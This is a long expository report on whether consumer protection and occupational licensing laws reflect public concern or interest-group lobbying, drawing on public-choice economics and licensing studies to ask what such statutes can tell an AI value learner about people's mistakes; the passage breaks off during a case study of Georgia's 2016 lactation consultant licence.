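# Interest groups and the origins of consumer protection statutes

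## Why statutes might record mistakes, and why they might not

Consumer protection statutes limit what sellers may offer the public, who may sell it, and on what terms. Some tax or ban a product. Others cap a price, require sellers to disclose facts, or reserve an occupation for licence holders. Legislatures usually justify these laws by pointing to buyers who lose out through fraud, danger or poor judgement, so a reader could take the statutes as a record of the choices people tend to get wrong. But sellers have asked for many of the same laws. Dairy farmers campaigned for taxes on margarine, and professional associations have campaigned for licences in their own fields. Organised groups like these, which seek laws their members favour, are called interest groups.

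Economists have argued for more than half a century about whether consumer protection statutes owe more to concern for consumers or to interest groups. The answer matters to AI researchers trying to build a value learner, an AI system that infers what people want from evidence such as their choices, statements and laws. If a legislature restricted a choice because people kept regretting it, a value learner could use the statute as a label, meaning evidence that the choice was a mistake. But if the legislature acted because a trade association wanted fewer competitors, the statute is mostly evidence of what the association wanted.

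### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose a borrower takes a short-term loan at a very high interest rate and renews it eight times. She may value money this month far more than money next year, or she may keep misjudging how soon she can repay. Her behaviour is the same either way, but an assistant that arranges a ninth renewal helps her in the first case and harms her in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person using a reward function R, which scores actions by how much the person values them, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the policy π, the full rule for what the person does in each situation. A pair (p, R) fits the observations whenever p(R) = π. Every R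 fits with some planner, because one can always define a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows π perfectly. An agent that acts on a guessed R cannot rule out losing at least half as much as it would in the worst case.

The usual way to choose among too many hypotheses is to prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair, and found absurd pairs among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and acts as she does regardless. In another, she is perfectly rational and values exactly what she did at every step, so nobody ever errs. Worse, any sensible pair (p, R) has a mirror image (−p, −R) of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite of everything and systematically fails to get it. Simplicity can't distinguish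 a sensible pair from its mirror image, so it fails as a guide even without their further claim that sensible pairs are a good deal more complex than absurd ones. They support that claim with a mostly qualitative argument and present it as a conjecture.

The observer lacks what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people probably want, or about what counts as roughly rational, that no amount of observation can supply. They point out that people judge each other's irrationality all the time and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. Much of consumer law's appeal as evidence is that it seems to record them. A later section discusses proposals to align AI with law.

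Even without lobbying, there are reasons to be cautious about treating statutes as records of mistakes. Judgements of rationality differ between cultures, and one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. Knowing that a bias exists is also not enough to measure it. An interest-rate ceiling, for example, sets the same limit for all borrowers, so a value learner would still have to work out which of them were making a mistake and how large it was.

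### The public-interest reading

Public-interest theory gives a reason to treat statutes as records of mistakes. It holds that legislatures adopt regulation to correct market failures such as fraud, danger or ignorance. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), described it, before attacking it, as the view that regulation exists mainly to protect and benefit the public or some large part of it. On this account, a legislature acts because it notices that buyers cannot tell sound goods from bad ones, or that they sign contracts they do not understand. The statute then contains information that no single purchase reveals.

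Even if the theory were wholly true, not every regulation would label a consumer's choice as a mistake. A limit on factory smoke corrects a market failure, but it protects the neighbours, and the factory's customers may have chosen well. A choice labelled as a mistake can still be rational. Someone who buys adulterated food believing it is pure has reasoned soundly from a false premise, but a value learner should still treat the purchase as a poor guide to her wishes.

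Stigler's own thesis was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and is designed and run mainly for its benefit. His method was to compare the form of a law with its stated purpose. Quotas on imported oil, officially justified by national defence, cost American consumers about $5 billion a year. A tariff would have served defence at lower cost, because the treasury would have kept the proceeds, and refiners would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive as the quotas. Stigler's explanation was that new refiners would have entered the industry to share a cash subsidy, whereas the quotas went to existing firms. He therefore hypothesised that any industry or occupation with enough political power will seek control over entry. A rule that keeps newcomers out gives incumbents (the firms and workers already in a market) what economists call rent (income above what competition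 would allow) without any visible payment from the state.

Stigler's most interesting test concerns weight limits on trucks. Every state had them by the early 1930s, and railways wanted them low where trucks competed with trains. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for a truck that served one railway station but only 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more, a distinction with no obvious bearing on road damage. In a regression across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits on four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where longer rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railways. In the same regression, he also found looser limits where the roads were better, as one would expect if the public was worried about its highways.

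The evidence on occupations was weaker. Stigler tried to predict when each state first regulated eleven occupations from their size and their concentration in cities. More than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. A retrospective essay in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses and gives the "as a rule" sentence as the main example. Economists nonetheless treated the article as the founding text on capture, meaning control of a law or agency by the industry it exists to regulate, at the public's expense. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article.

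### Who finds it worthwhile to lobby

The people in any one industry are a small minority of voters, so an industry's success in a democracy is puzzling. The standard explanation comes from public choice, the study of politics on the assumption that voters, lobbyists and officials pursue their own interests. An invented example shows how the explanation works.

Suppose a legislature considers a rule that would exclude some competitors from a trade, raising the income of the 1,000 remaining practitioners by $10,000 each and costing five million consumers $3 each. The practitioners would gain $10 million and the consumers would lose $15 million, a net loss of $5 million. For a consumer, the half hour it takes to read the bill is probably worth more than the $3 at stake. A practitioner who gives $100 to a campaign fund risks only 1 per cent of the possible gain, and if all 1,000 contribute,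 the fund receives $100,000. Stigler described the result as a filter through which a political system acts on the strong preferences of some minorities and disregards the weak preferences of majorities. If the rule passes, the statute will imply that consumers were mistaken to hire the excluded competitors, even though on these figures doing so saved them money.

But this account has a gap, which Olson (1965) had already identified in *The Logic of Collective Action*. A practitioner who keeps the $100 still benefits from the rule if it passes, and one missing payment is unlikely to affect whether it does. Olson argued that rational, self-interested people will not work for a shared goal unless their group is small, something compels them, or contributors get a separate reward. A thousand practitioners is a large group by this standard, and so are most professions.

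Olson explained professional lobbying as a by-product of associations that people join for other reasons. The American Medical Association helped members to defend malpractice suits and published journals they needed; 89 per cent of doctors in one Michigan survey received its *Journal*. Businesses organise more easily because many industries contain few firms. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers have neither advantage, and Olson wrote that although they are at least as numerous as any other group in society, they have no organisation to match those of the producers.

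ProMarket (2021) credits Olson with the premise behind Stigler's theory, that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers do. Stigler was more guarded, writing that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour and noting in a footnote that nobody had tested the by-product idea. In the example, Olson's argument means that the $10,000 stake is not enough by itself, and that it matters a great deal whether the practitioners already have an association with members, dues and a newsletter.

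### Competition and coalition

Regulated prices are often below the level a monopolist would choose, so organised producers do not always win. Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains this by modelling a politician who seeks support from both producers and consumers. A higher price gains support from producers and loses it among consumers, so the politician raises the price until a further rise would lose as much support as it gained. The resulting price lies between the competitive and monopoly prices, and consumers keep some benefit even though they are badly organised.

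Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) concentrated on the groups. *Virtuous Capture* (Wansley 2015) quotes Becker's comparison of politicians to company managers, with pressure groups as the owners who hire and dismiss them. Becker's main addition was that waste affects which rules pass. In the example, consumers lose $1.50 for every dollar the practitioners gain, which gives consumers more reason to resist than a plain transfer would. Other things equal, the more wasteful of two rules should therefore meet more opposition and pass less often. But other things are seldom equal when the losers are five million strangers with $3 each at stake, so this check on waste is probably weakest in the kind of law this report concerns.

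Peltzman later restated Stigler's thesis in less absolute terms. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still hamper competition. One of his examples is the requirement that drug makers prove new medicines safe and effective, which large established firms can afford much more easily than small innovators.

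Mixed laws of this sort often have sponsors with different motives. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalled his puzzlement, as a government economist reviewing proposed regulations, that people from the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules and that some feared he would succeed in removing them. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists campaign for it on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day each week. Regulators are content too, since the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such ventures succeed best when they address a broad public concern, which provides a respectable reason for a rule that also transfers money. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) called his theory perhaps novel but crude, and it describes coalitions more than it measures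 them.

The bootleggers' support for the rule gives a value learner no evidence about whether drinkers regret drinking. The Baptists' testimony could be strong evidence because they may have seen the harm at first hand, although some of them would object to Sunday drinking even by people who never regret it. The coalition's success does not show that the rule works, since part of the trade moves to the bootleggers.

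### Putting a number on political weight

How much lobbying distorts the law depends on political weight, which is how much a group's gains count in a lawmaker's decision compared with the gains of unorganised people. The most widely used model comes from *Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994) and was built to explain tariffs. Each organised group offers the government contributions that depend on which policy it adopts. The government values both contributions and voters' welfare, and it picks the policy that gives it the best combination of the two.

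Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, an empirical study that borrows the title, set out a simpler version with the same result. Let W be the welfare of the whole population, Wᵢ the welfare of organised group i, and Cᵢ what that group pays. Measured in units of contributions, the government's payoff is ψW + ΣCᵢ, where ψ is the weight on social welfare. Each group's payoff is Wᵢ − Cᵢ. If the parties bargain to the policy that maximises the sum of their payoffs, the contributions cancel, and what remains is

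ψW + ΣWᵢ.

The welfare of people in organised groups appears in this sum twice, once in W and once in their group's Wᵢ. The lawmaker therefore acts as if their welfare had weight 1 + ψ and everyone else's had weight ψ.

In the example, the practitioners' gain counts as 10(1 + ψ) and the consumers' loss as 15ψ, in millions of dollars, so the rule passes if ψ is below 2. Goldberg and Maggi estimated from 1983 data on American non-tariff trade barriers that welfare had about 0.98 of the total weight and contributions 0.02, which makes ψ about 49. At that value the rule fails by a wide margin. A lobby whose members gained $10 million could win only if consumers lost no more than about $10.2 million, or two per cent more than the gain.

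If consumer law worked like this, statutes that do much net damage would be rare, but it would be rash to rely on that. *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?* (Imai, Katayama and Krishna, 2006) simulated a simpler world in which organised industries get quotas whenever imports surge, and the standard method still produced estimates consistent with the Grossman–Helpman model. The weight on welfare may also vary. In *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics* (Grossman and Helpman, 1994), parties behave as if maximising a weighted sum of the welfare of informed voters and of interest-group members. *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (Grossman and Helpman, 2000) explains that welfare counts for less when fewer voters are knowledgeable and when campaign spending sways the rest more easily. An obscure licensing bill attracts far less attention than a tariff on cars, and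 the next section describes a model of licensing built on these weights.

Two further problems would remain even if ψ were high. First, lobbies also supply information, as Grossman and Helpman stress, so a lawmaker who sincerely cares about welfare can still act on a profession's exaggerated account of the dangers of amateurs. Second, W includes practitioners' welfare as well as consumers', so a lawmaker who cared only about W would pass a rule that gave practitioners $10 million even if it cost consumers $9 million.

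### Three separate questions

A law that an interest group lobbied for may still benefit the public. Kahn (1990), in *The Politics of Unregulation*, objected that much of the public choice literature concludes that a policy harms the public because a group benefits from it. The models do not support that inference. If the rule in the example also spared each consumer $4 of injury from incompetent work, consumers would gain $5 million on balance, and the practitioners would still gain $10,000 each and hire the same lobbyist. Wansley goes further and argues that legislators should sometimes cultivate interest groups, for instance by subsidising clean-energy firms that will later lobby for a carbon tax.

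The following sections therefore treat three questions separately: who asked for the law, whether it addressed a real problem, and whether consumers gained from it. Hearings, drafts and lobbying records help show who asked for the law. Evidence of fraud, injury or regret among buyers before the law passed helps show whether the problem was real, and it is the most directly relevant to whether a label is correct. The law's effect on consumers appears later, in prices, quality and access. That effect can be bad even where the original problem was serious, if the legislature chose a clumsy remedy or one that suited incumbents.

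The same questions apply where a legislature did nothing. Kahn observes that small, well-organised groups can block rules as well as obtain them, and notes that cotton and textile interests helped weaken standards for flammable fabrics. A value learner that inferred from the weak standard that buyers accepted the risk would be mistaking the industry's preference for the buyers' own.

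## Occupational licensing in the United States, 1870 to 2020

About one in five employed American adults holds an occupational licence, a government permit legally required for a particular job. R Street's *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways* (2026) puts the average requirement at 362 days of education, one state exam and almost $300 in fees. Legislatures usually justify licences as protection for customers who cannot tell good work from bad in advance. A value learner built on this justification would treat each licensing law as a label on the choice to hire someone without the qualifications.

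States can also choose two milder options: certification, which reserves a job title for people with proven qualifications but lets others do the work, and registration, which only requires practitioners to notify the state. Under certification, a customer can decide that the title isn't worth the extra money and hire someone cheaper. Licensing prevents even a well-informed customer from doing that, so justifying it requires a stronger claim that customers judge poorly or that bad work harms other people.

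### How licensing spread

Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, traced when each of the 48 contiguous states regulated each of more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. Their data come from the text of the laws and cover more than 90 per cent of regulated jobs. The data omit city ordinances, which affect few workers outside construction.

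In 1950 about 5 per cent of American workers were in occupations that required a licence, and by 2020 the share was over 20 per cent. Part of the rise came from growth in occupations that states already licensed. If legislatures had passed no new licensing laws after 1950, the share would still have reached about 12 per cent. New laws account for the rest, and legislatures passed them fastest in the early 1970s.

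Certification and registration each always covered less than 1 per cent of workers, and states later replaced more than half of these milder laws with licences. States very rarely loosened regulation. They permanently repealed fewer than 5 per cent of the policies in the data, and some of those repeals came after the trade had nearly disappeared, as with horseshoers, ore assayers and watchmakers. The survival of an old licence is therefore weak evidence that anyone has recently considered whether customers need it.

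States also copied their neighbours. Before 1940, a state that had not yet regulated an occupation had a 1.9 per cent chance of doing so in an average year, and the chance was 2.8 percentage points higher if all the neighbouring states had already acted. The link weakened later but remained large relative to the average. California, New York and Texas together originated roughly a quarter of the policies. Copying can be sensible, because a legislature saves drafting costs and can see how the law worked next door, but forty similar statutes may therefore reflect far fewer than forty independent judgements.

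### A model with both motives

Carollo and colleagues explain these patterns with a model that allows for both public-interest theory and public choice. As in Grossman and Helpman's work on tariffs, organised groups, in this case professional associations, offer a politician support, so the politician gives their members' welfare more weight than other people's. Unlike the tariffs in that work, which are purely wasteful, a licence can do some good. Licensing also costs money to administer, including a fixed cost of setting up the system, so the model predicts that occupations with few practitioners will be slower to become licensed.

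Suppose a licence already requires some training and the legislature considers requiring a little more. Let g be the percentage by which the extra training raises what customers will pay for the work. Let c be its cost to the average worker, as a percentage of income. The training raises wages in two ways: better work attracts more demand, and the cost of entry keeps some people out. Leaving licence fees aside, the percentage rise in the wage is

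(εg + σc) / (ε + σ),

where ε measures how readily customers switch to other services and σ how readily workers switch to other occupations. The wage rise is thus an average of what the training is worth to customers and what it costs entrants.

Society gains from more training as long as g is greater than c. Each extra month of training adds less than the one before, so the best standard is the one at which g equals c. At that point, the formula gives a wage rise of exactly c. An association member whose own cost is below c still gains from a stricter rule, and so has reason to lobby for one. Unless the politician cares only about social welfare, the final rule is too strict. If members faced higher costs than the average worker, the rule would be too lax.

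Carollo and colleagues expect licensing requirements usually to be too strict, because most licensing statutes exempt existing practitioners from all or part of a new requirement, a practice called grandfathering. Suppose ε and σ are equal, and another month of training is worth 2 per cent to customers and costs an entrant 3 per cent. Wages then rise by 2.5 per cent. Customers lose because they pay 2.5 per cent more for work they value 2 per cent more, and entrants lose because the training costs them more than the 2.5 per cent they gain in wages. Fully grandfathered practitioners get the same wage increase without having to do the extra training.

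In the model, lobbying can also produce a useful rule even when the politician gives social welfare no weight. With the cost still at 3 per cent, training that customers do not value raises wages by 1.5 per cent, entirely by making practitioners scarcer. Training that customers value at 10 per cent raises wages by 6.5 per cent. The association will offer far more for a rule requiring the valued training, so a politician who sold laws to the highest bidder would tend to license surgeons before florists. Practitioners need the law because without it they cannot credibly prove their training, and customers will pay only for the average quality in the market.

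States may therefore license dangerous occupations more often than safe ones even if legislators did not care about danger. The legislature's motive does not affect the accuracy of a value learner's labels, which depends on whether customers did badly with untrained practitioners. The strictness of the rule is a bigger problem. On this model, a licence is some evidence that training is worth having, but the number of hours it requires will usually overstate how much the training is worth.

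### Evidence of public purposes

Carollo and colleagues measured the danger in an occupation with an index built from survey data on how serious a mistake in the job would be and how often and how freely the worker makes decisions. Because having a licence might lead workers to describe their jobs as consequential, the researchers used scores predicted from written descriptions of each occupation's tasks. In 2020, a state was about 7 percentage points more likely to regulate an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on the index. Task complexity had an effect of the same size, and direct contact with customers had a slightly larger one. These differences are large given that states regulated only about 17 per cent of the state–occupation pairs in the sample.

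The form of regulation also matches the problem to some extent. States tended to license work that is risky and complex, certify work that is complex but not especially risky, and require registration for work that is risky but simple. This is roughly what one would expect if certification is meant to inform customers and licensing is meant to keep dangerous people out. However, the pattern rests on few certification and registration laws. In 2020 the sample contained 6,173 licensing policies and fewer than 300 of the other two kinds.

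Over time licensing moved towards occupations where the case for it was weaker. Lawyers, pharmacists and physicians, among the first to be regulated, scored near the top on risk and complexity. By the late 1940s states were regulating hairdressers and manicurists, and the average newly regulated occupation was no riskier than a typical job and somewhat less complex. These averages rose again after 1950, partly because new occupations had appeared. Among occupations of similar age, states still tended to regulate the riskier ones first.

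Barbers are the most obvious exception to the link between risk and regulation. They score well below average on both danger and complexity, yet every state licenses them. *When Licensure Was a Weapon* (Smith, 2026), an opinion essay, describes how Missouri began licensing barbers at the end of the nineteenth century. Members of the barbers' unions faced competition from discount barbers, weekend barbers and graduates of eight-week barber colleges. The unions argued that the public needed protection from barber's itch, a contagious rash that a dirty razor, brush or towel could in principle transmit. Dan Lucas, a Black barber who owned what a local paper called the most popular shop in Kansas City, regarded the law as a racket run mainly for white unions. He refused to comply and was arrested and fined.

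Stigler compared the form of oil quotas with their stated purpose, and the same comparison is useful here. Barber's itch was a real disease, but a rule requiring clean towels and razors would have addressed it without restricting who could cut hair. The disease supports labeling the choice of a dirty shop, but it gives a value learner very little information about people who went to a clean barber on a Saturday because he was cheap.

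### Evidence of private ones

The timing of laws provides better evidence about who asked for them. Carollo and colleagues collected the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations. These occupations, which include accountants, dentists, nurses and estate agents, account for about a fifth of licensed workers. Within five years of an association's founding, the probability that the state regulated the occupation rose by over 20 percentage points relative to states without an association. The probability had not been rising unusually fast before the founding. The founding of a national association had no such effect, as one would expect if the lobbying that mattered took place in state capitals.

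Civil engineers are an exception. Their national society at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states, and the founding of their state associations had no visible effect on regulation. An association's effect on regulation therefore seems to depend on what it wants, and not merely on the occupation becoming more organised.

Practitioners may have founded these associations because they already wanted a law, in which case the founding marks the start of a campaign and is not an independent cause. A Maryland nurses' association reported in 1906 that state registration had been the principal early work of nearly all such societies, and that twelve of the twenty-one had already succeeded. In either case, practitioners asked for the law. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Olson's account, in which professional lobbying is a by-product of associations that people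 join for other reasons. If Olson's account were complete, influence should grow slowly as journals and insurance attract members, but the estimated effect appears almost at once and then levels off.

A second test uses immigration before 1940. Incumbents have more to gain from a barrier when newcomers are arriving, but immigrants may also choose states and trades for reasons connected with regulation. Carollo and colleagues therefore predicted arrivals from how many people had recently come from each country, where earlier migrants from that country had settled, and which occupations those migrants worked in in other states. One extra predicted immigrant per native worker over five years raised the conditional probability of regulation by 11 per cent, and the effect on licensing alone was slightly larger.

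One immigrant per native worker is an enormous inflow, so ordinary inflows would have had much smaller effects. The estimates are also smaller when the window is ten years instead of five. Customers may have had real difficulty judging foreign training, but the citizenship requirements in many of the statutes are hard to justify on that ground. Wisconsin's 1913 accountancy law had such a requirement, which a historian of the profession describes as important protection against British competitors.

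Professions seem to have driven later licensing laws less directly. After 1980, the number of practitioners in a state predicted new licences poorly, but party control predicted them fairly well. Unified Democratic governments were more likely to adopt new licences, and unified Republican governments were less likely to. Congress also in effect required states to license some occupations, including commercial drivers and nursing assistants. A value learner that applied the same discount for lobbying to every licence would probably discount these later laws too much.

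Carollo and colleagues retell a story, possibly apocryphal, from a 1952 report by the Council of State Governments. A governor asks the representatives of a trade whether they want a licence to protect the public or to create a monopoly, and their spokesman replies that they want "a little of each". On the evidence above, this fairly describes the average licence, though the balance between public protection and monopoly plainly differs between surgeons and barbers.

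### Prices, quality and welfare

Customers usually pay more in licensed industries, as Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons (2018) note, but higher prices alone do not show harm, because customers may be getting better work. According to Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing*, from an encyclopedia entry by Timmons, the costs of licensing very likely outweigh its benefits.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to weigh the costs of licensing against its benefits. They studied occupations that some states license and others do not, such as opticians, who need a licence in Texas but not in Louisiana. They compared a state's workers in an occupation with workers in the same occupation in other states and with workers in other occupations in the same state. They estimated that moving from no licensing to full licensing raised wages by 15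 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, and cut employment by 29 per cent.

Kleiner and Soltas used these changes to infer who gained and who lost, under the assumptions of their model. If higher wages fully made up for the cost of training, people would not avoid the occupation, so the fall in employment measures the loss to workers. If customers valued the improvement more than the price increase, they would spend more on the service, so the change in total spending measures the effect on them. Kleiner and Soltas concluded that customers' greater willingness to pay offset 80 per cent of the price rise, and that higher wages covered about 60 per cent of the cost of the required training. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12 per cent.

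Workers bore about 70 per cent of that loss, which is surprising if licensing is seen as a transfer from customers to practitioners. The explanation is that incumbents who are exempt from the new requirement earn the higher wage without meeting it, while later entrants must meet it in full. Future entrants are even harder to organise than consumers, since many do not yet know they will want to enter the occupation.

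These figures are of little use for judging the occupations with the best case for a licence, because every state licenses physicians and lawyers, which leaves no unlicensed state for comparison. Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing benefited customers more in occupations that more states license. Extending that trend, they estimated that licensing raises willingness to pay by 50 per cent in occupations that every state licenses, enough to make it beneficial on balance. They estimated no increase in occupations that no state licenses. These estimates extrapolate to the edge of the data, but they agree with the finding that states tend to license risky work.

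Kleiner and Soltas measure what a service is worth to customers by what customers will pay for it. They acknowledge that some customers may undervalue training, for instance when they hire a handyman for a job that needs an electrician, and that licensing could then do more good than they estimate. They assume such mistakes away, as any analysis based on people's choices must. Their estimate of the welfare effects of licensing is the most careful one, but a value learner cannot use it to check whether customers were making mistakes. That check requires direct evidence of what happened to the people who hired unlicensed practitioners.

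Such evidence is thinner, and most of it finds little effect. The Institute for Justice's *Across Occupations, Research Finds Licensing Benefits Few but Costs Many* reports the same. The institute is a law firm that sues to overturn licensing rules, but the studies it cites are by academic economists. The report's table of earlier research lists findings that stricter rules for dentists had no effect on dental health and that certification of New York teachers had no effect on test scores. One study of estate agents did find a benefit, which was fewer complaints.

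Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, compared licensed and unlicensed drivers using passenger ratings and measurements of how they drove. Uber sends the nearest car, so passengers were matched with drivers more or less at random. The study found no consistent evidence that a licence improved the ride, either when comparing New York City with New Jersey or when Houston ended licensing. This is strong evidence about Uber, but Uber tracks and rates its drivers, and those checks may provide much of the protection that a licence would provide for a taxi hailed in the street.

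Cramer (2026), in *The trade-offs of changing occupational licensing requirements*, reports that Wisconsin cut the training it requires of cosmetologists by 250 hours without any apparent rise in disciplinary action over safety. This suggests those hours did little for customers, as Carollo and colleagues' model would predict, but it does not show that cosmetologists need no training. Disciplinary records are also a rough measure, since they depend on customers complaining and the board responding.

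Some studies find that licensing raised quality. Yu, in *The Effects of Occupational Licensing Stringency*, examined changes in the rules for American schoolteachers between 1991 and 2007. Stricter requirements, mostly for academic coursework, raised the bottom of the range of selectivity among the colleges secondary teachers had graduated from. This result concerns who teaches, not what pupils learn. The evidence on midwives is more direct. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, found that early twentieth-century licensing laws reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent. Midwifery was close to the ideal case for licensing because childbirth was dangerous and mothers had little means of judging a midwife's training beforehand.

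Economists disagree about how licensing affects employment. Redbird (2017) found in *The New Closed Shop?* that licensing increased employment, and argued that formal rules can open an occupation to people whom informal barriers had kept out. In response, Deyo and colleagues noted that earlier research had generally found lower employment and higher wages. Kleiner and Soltas's estimates support those earlier findings.

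Writers on both sides of the licensing debate now cite Johnson's 2026 review, *Occupational Licensing in the United States*. Cramer cites it to support the view that licensing is most useful where customers cannot judge quality in advance and bad work endangers health or safety. In *Freeing Workers to Work* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Miron cites the same review when asserting that the evidence does not support the claim that licences keep out low-quality providers. Both can be right if a minority of the occupations that states license meet the conditions Cramer describes.

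Even in medicine, where those conditions clearly hold, a restriction can go further than quality requires. According to figures from Gottlieb and Nicholson (2026), quoted in Conversable Economist, the US population grew by 50 per cent between 1980 and 2025 and the number of people over 64 by 140 per cent, while first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34 per cent. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for each place. Licensing rules are only one of several constraints on the supply of doctors, but the figures illustrate why evidence that patients are right to want a qualified doctor does not establish that the number of qualified doctors is about right.

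### Who sits on the boards

Legislatures often leave a licensing board to decide much of what a practitioner must know and what work the occupation covers, and practitioners usually control the board. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, examined nearly 1,800 state boards and found that the law required about 85 per cent of them to have a majority of active licence holders. The usual reason is expertise, since only a dentist can readily tell whether another dentist's work was negligent. But board members also compete with the people they admit, and according to Econlib many of them own or have financial ties to the schools that applicants must attend.

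Allensworth's later book, *The Licensing Racket* (2025), is harsher. Freakonomics' *Is Professional Licensing a Racket* quotes the book's description of boards as "a thicket of self-dealing and ineptitude" that keeps good workers out and protects bad ones who are already licensed. If that is right, boards fail at the task their expertise was supposed to qualify them for.

The dispute reached the Supreme Court in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). North Carolina's dental board consisted of six practising dentists elected by other dentists, one hygienist and one consumer. In the early 2000s, non-dentists began to offer teeth whitening at lower prices. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and seldom about injuries. The board then sent at least 47 official letters ordering whitening businesses to stop, and many did. State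 law reserved dentistry for dentists but did not specify that dentistry included teeth whitening.

The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an illegal agreement among competitors. The board replied that it was a state agency and so exempt from federal antitrust law. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. Justice Alito argued in dissent that a state agency is part of the state regardless of who staffs it, that states had run such boards for generations, and that courts would struggle to decide when practitioners control a board.

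The ruling left open whether whitening by non-dentists was dangerous, although the Commission had found considerable evidence that it was safe. Legislatures can still reserve whitening for dentists by statute, or keep a board of dentists and supervise it. Someone who looked up the practical limits of dentistry in North Carolina in 2008 would have found a ban on cheap whitening that no legislator had voted for. A value learner should therefore give a board's interpretation less weight as a label than the statute it interprets, particularly when the complaints on file are about prices.

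### Licensing beyond public safety

Most of this criticism assumes that a licence is justified only if it protects the public from harm. Robinson (2018) rejects that assumption in *The Multiple Justifications of Occupational Licensing*. He accepts that many licences go too far but argues that licensing has other legitimate purposes: fostering communities of knowledge and competence, supporting relationships of trust, and sheltering producers from some market pressure.

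The argument about knowledge starts from the fact that professionals share most of their expertise. Doctors learn from cases that other doctors write up, and lawyers rely on standards that no single lawyer could maintain. People invest more in shared knowledge if they expect to spend their careers among others who have mastered it. Comparing a licensed practitioner with an unlicensed one would miss this benefit, because the unlicensed one can use the same knowledge without having helped to sustain it.

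Trust matters most when a client has to reveal something or hand over control. A person who tells a lawyer about a crime needs to know that the lawyer will keep the secret, even when the lawyer could gain by disclosing it. Customer ratings offer poor protection because a client may never discover that an adviser was disloyal. A licence that the state can revoke gives the adviser a lasting reason to behave well when nobody is watching.

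Sheltering producers is the most controversial of the three purposes, because it protects income that economists would call rent. An accountant who can easily be undercut by a more compliant rival will find it harder to refuse to sign misleading accounts. A legislature may also want people in a trade to have a secure living, as it does when it sets a minimum wage. On this view, raising practitioners' income can be one of the law's purposes, and evidence that they lobbied for it is no more damning than evidence that workers lobbied for the minimum wage. Robinson concludes that elected legislatures are better placed than courts to weigh such aims.

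The case for licensing is strongest for professions whose work affects people other than the client. Investors, for example, rely on audited accounts that they did not pay for. Kleiner and Soltas assume there are no effects on third parties, so their estimates would miss part of this benefit. The case is weaker for barbers and florists, who handle little confidential information and seldom have to refuse a customer's wishes for the public good. Certification could also preserve much of the shared training without banning anyone from the trade. The argument about a secure living would justify a licence for any trade whose members would like to earn more, even at the expense of entrants who may be poorer than they are.

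Accepting Robinson's defence would make licensing laws less useful as labels, even if it made them easier to justify. A legislature can legitimately adopt a licence to sustain a profession's knowledge or its members' income without implying that any customer chose badly. A value learner would need to know which purpose the legislature had and whether evidence supported it. Some states commission a sunrise review, an official study of whether a proposed licence is needed, before they vote. In Georgia, one such review advised against a licence that the legislature later adopted.

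## The Georgia lactation consultant licence and independent reviews of licensing bills

Lactation consultants help mothers breastfeed by watching a feed, looking for the cause of pain or poor weight gain, and suggesting changes. Anyone in Georgia could do this work for pay until 2016, when the legislature passed a law reserving most of it for holders of one private certificate. The state agreed not to enforce the law while a lawsuit was under way, and Georgia's Supreme Court struck it down in 2023. The lawsuit produced sworn evidence about whether mothers or babies had been harmed, which is scarce for most licensed occupations.

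The dispute concerned two private certificates, which Chief Justice Boggs (2023) described in *Raffensperger v. Jackson et al*. International Board Certified Lactation Consultants (board-certified consultants) must complete 14 courses in health sciences, 95 hours of training in lactation and at least 300 hours of supervised clinical work. Certified Lactation Counselors (counsellors) take a 52-hour course and pass an exam. The 2016 law would have licensed only the board-certified consultants.

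### The campaign and the council's advice

Board-certified lactation consultants led the campaign for the licence. *Too Many Licenses?* (Sanchez, Smith Pohl and Knepper, 2022) quotes a 2014 newsletter in which the consultants' professional body, the United States Lactation Consultant Association (USLCA), told members that its advocacy would help each of them "have a more prosperous career". The formal applicant in Georgia was a maternal health coalition, but Leah Aldridge, a lawyer and board-certified consultant, worked with it for more than five years to find sponsors and meet legislators. When the USLCA (2016) gave Aldridge an award, it praised the law for opening a path to payment by insurers.

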